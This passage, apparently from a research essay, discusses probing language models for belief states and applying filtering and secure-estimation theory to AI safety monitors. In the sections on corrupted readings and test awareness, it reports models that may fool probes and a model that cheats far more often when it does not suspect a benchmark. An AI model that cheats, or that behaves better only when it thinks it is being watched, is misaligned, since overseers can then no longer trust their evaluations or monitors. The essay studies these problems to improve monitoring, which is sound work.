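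Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out a weakness of that source. Its belief states can be computed linearly from the next-token probabilities, so no linear probe can show which of the two a model represents. They designed three more families of sources and tested six ordinary language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on a total of 40 sources that the models had not been trained on. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F...", for example), from which the model had to work out the pattern.

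The models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source. In two of the new families, the activations gave a better estimate of the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions with a different belief. Doing this in the final third of the layers shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not.

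The high R² overstates how much history the activations contain. Balcells and colleagues repeated the probing on sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before it. For three of the four families, the probes still recovered beliefs based on the latest letters surprisingly well. The main test model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted only about as well as a method that uses only the last few letters, typically three to five. Its activations seemed to contain more useful information than its output reflected.

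A transformer may therefore approximate a filter by using a short window of recent tokens, without updating a belief at every step. Dai and colleagues found this in a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state source. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its final step almost exactly matched the best linear rule for the last eight tokens.

Sattar and colleagues' June 2026 result is closer to the Kalman filter. They trained networks with two linear layers to predict a system's future outputs from a limited number of past inputs and outputs, without giving them the system's equations. After a linear change of coordinates, they compared the numbers in the middle layer with the estimates of a Kalman filter that used the equations.

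| Simulated system | State variables | Mean R² against the Kalman filter's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 4 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Underwater vehicle | 8 | 0.994–0.995 |
| Aircraft | 10 | 0.979–0.980 |

The variable recovered least accurately in the aircraft model had an R² of only 0.82 to 0.84. Sattar and colleagues also prove that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the gap to the Kalman filter shrinks with more training data. Their networks are much simpler than transformers, but the result shows that a network trained only to predict can learn to compute a filter's estimates internally.

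Beliefs are harder to recover in ordinary-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it slightly in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents and probed it for the hidden direction.

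The best probe identified the direction 58% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew the first model's exact probabilities was right 76% of the time. The probe's R² against the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49. For a second transformer, trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random among all eight, R² on the same test was 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a small part from information about which direction could follow which.

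### Whose beliefs are they?

If a model already combines the evidence in its context, a probe reading taken late in a conversation may contain most of the history that an outside filter would add. The filter might then be unnecessary, and it could do harm if it counted overlapping readings as independent evidence.

A model's estimates about its input are different from a monitor's estimates about the model. Suppose a user who claims to be a chemistry teacher asks about a dangerous reaction. The model's activations might represent a 90% probability that the user is a teacher. The monitor has to estimate the probability that the model will give harmful instructions, which also depends on the model's training and on chance in sampling. Training a model to predict text favours keeping information about the user, but gives no similar reason to keep a running estimate of the model's own safety.

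The two kinds of belief partly overlap, because a model's reply is also text that it predicts. This may partly explain why probes can forecast whether an answer will be correct. But a late reading can miss information that a safety team needs, as Doda's last-token probes did with jailbreaks.

The choice of layer matters too. According to the blog post on belief states, in some of the researchers' other experiments the beliefs were spread over earlier layers and poorly represented in the last one. Their explanation is that two beliefs can imply the same next token but different text later on, and the last layer needs only the information that predicts the next token. An outside filter is therefore most likely to help when it tracks something the model doesn't need for its next prediction and takes its readings from layers where that information is still present.

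### Corrupted readings

Both users and models can cause probes to give wrong readings, possibly on purpose, whereas weather instruments fail by accident. Control engineers have studied how many bad sensors an estimate can tolerate.

If three sensors measure the same position and read 2, 2 and 7, an observer can assume that the third is wrong. If four sensors read 2, 2, 7 and 7, the observer can't tell which pair is right. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove the general rule for linear systems. When up to s sensors may be corrupted, the readings determine a unique state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Recovery is therefore impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

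The factor of 2 comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings, in which different sets of up to s sensors are faulty. Only the remaining sensors can show which explanation is right, so they have to be enough to determine the state on their own.

A majority of uncorrupted sensors isn't always enough to recover an object's position. Suppose two sensors measure position and a third measures velocity. If one position sensor always reads 5 too high, the two position readings disagree, but the velocity reading can't be used to tell which is right, because both positions change at the same speed.

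Fawzi and colleagues show that such cases are exceptions. For almost all linear systems, an observer can recover the state when fewer than half the sensors are corrupted, once it has as many rounds of readings as there are state variables. Their ideal method finds the state that implies the fewest corrupted sensors, which can take an impractical amount of computation. A faster method minimises the total disagreement between the estimated state and the readings, but works under somewhat stricter conditions. For readings of 2, 2 and 7 of the same quantity, it gives the median, 2. If the third reading changed to 1,000, the median would still be 2, but the average would jump from 3.7 to 335. A Kalman filter with fixed gains responds in proportion to each reading, so it has the same weakness as the average.

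These guarantees require known linear dynamics, exact readings from the uncorrupted sensors, and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the condition for perfect recovery only for systems without noise. None of these requirements holds exactly for a language model.

The probes also differ from separate weather instruments because they all read activations from the same computation. One unusual prompt could mislead most of them at once, and taking a vote among them wouldn't remove biases they share. A developer would get more protection by combining probes with other evidence, such as a separate model that reads the text and a log of what the agent did.

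### Models that suspect a test

The atmosphere also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing a forecast, but language models often suspect that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

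Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the results. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded from internal readings that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema points out that one can't tell from these percentages whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

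A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) in an environment with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

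A change of this size would matter for calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on runs in which 7% involve cheating, but the rate in real use is 34%. Even if the activations in each kind of run looked the same as before, the developer would need to multiply the odds the monitor gives for cheating by about 6.8, so a stated probability of 0.50 should be 0.87.

In practice the activations would probably differ too. If a model suspects it is being tested in nearly every recorded run, the developer has almost no data on how its activations evolve when it doesn't. A surrogate fitted to those runs could leave out the suspicion, and a similar omission made Ullah and Schiff's neuron model fail during seizures. Recordings from ordinary use would help, where privacy rules allow them, although labelled examples of misbehaviour would be scarce. A developer could also train a probe for the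 suspicion and check the monitor's calibration separately for high and low readings of that probe.

### Making a model easier to read

Engineers can sometimes change a system to make it easier to measure, but forecasters can't do this with the atmosphere. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a suitable feedback controller can make a linear system as resistant to corrupted sensors as possible, while leaving engineers almost free to choose how quickly the system settles. The controller must be able to influence every part of the state and must receive uncorrupted readings.

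Developers of language models could try something similar through training. In a small experiment, transformers learned to move around a grid while seeing only the nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their position from the history. A linear probe decoded the exact position about 71% of the time in a transformer trained only on the usual next-token prediction, and about 95% of the time in transformers also trained to predict further ahead.

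A more flexible probe couldn't recover the position from the ordinary transformer either, so the extra training seems to have added information rather than just rearranging what was already there. The difference grew in models four times as large. Several ways of training a model to predict ahead worked about equally well, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one technique.

Such training could make each reading more informative for data assimilation, but it could also leave less for a filter to add. It would help most with facts that a model needs to predict what comes next, such as whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action. It gives no reason to expect a hidden goal to become easier to read. A sensible next test would use an agent with real tools and probe it for permissions and for the origin of each instruction, since the correct answers would be in the log.
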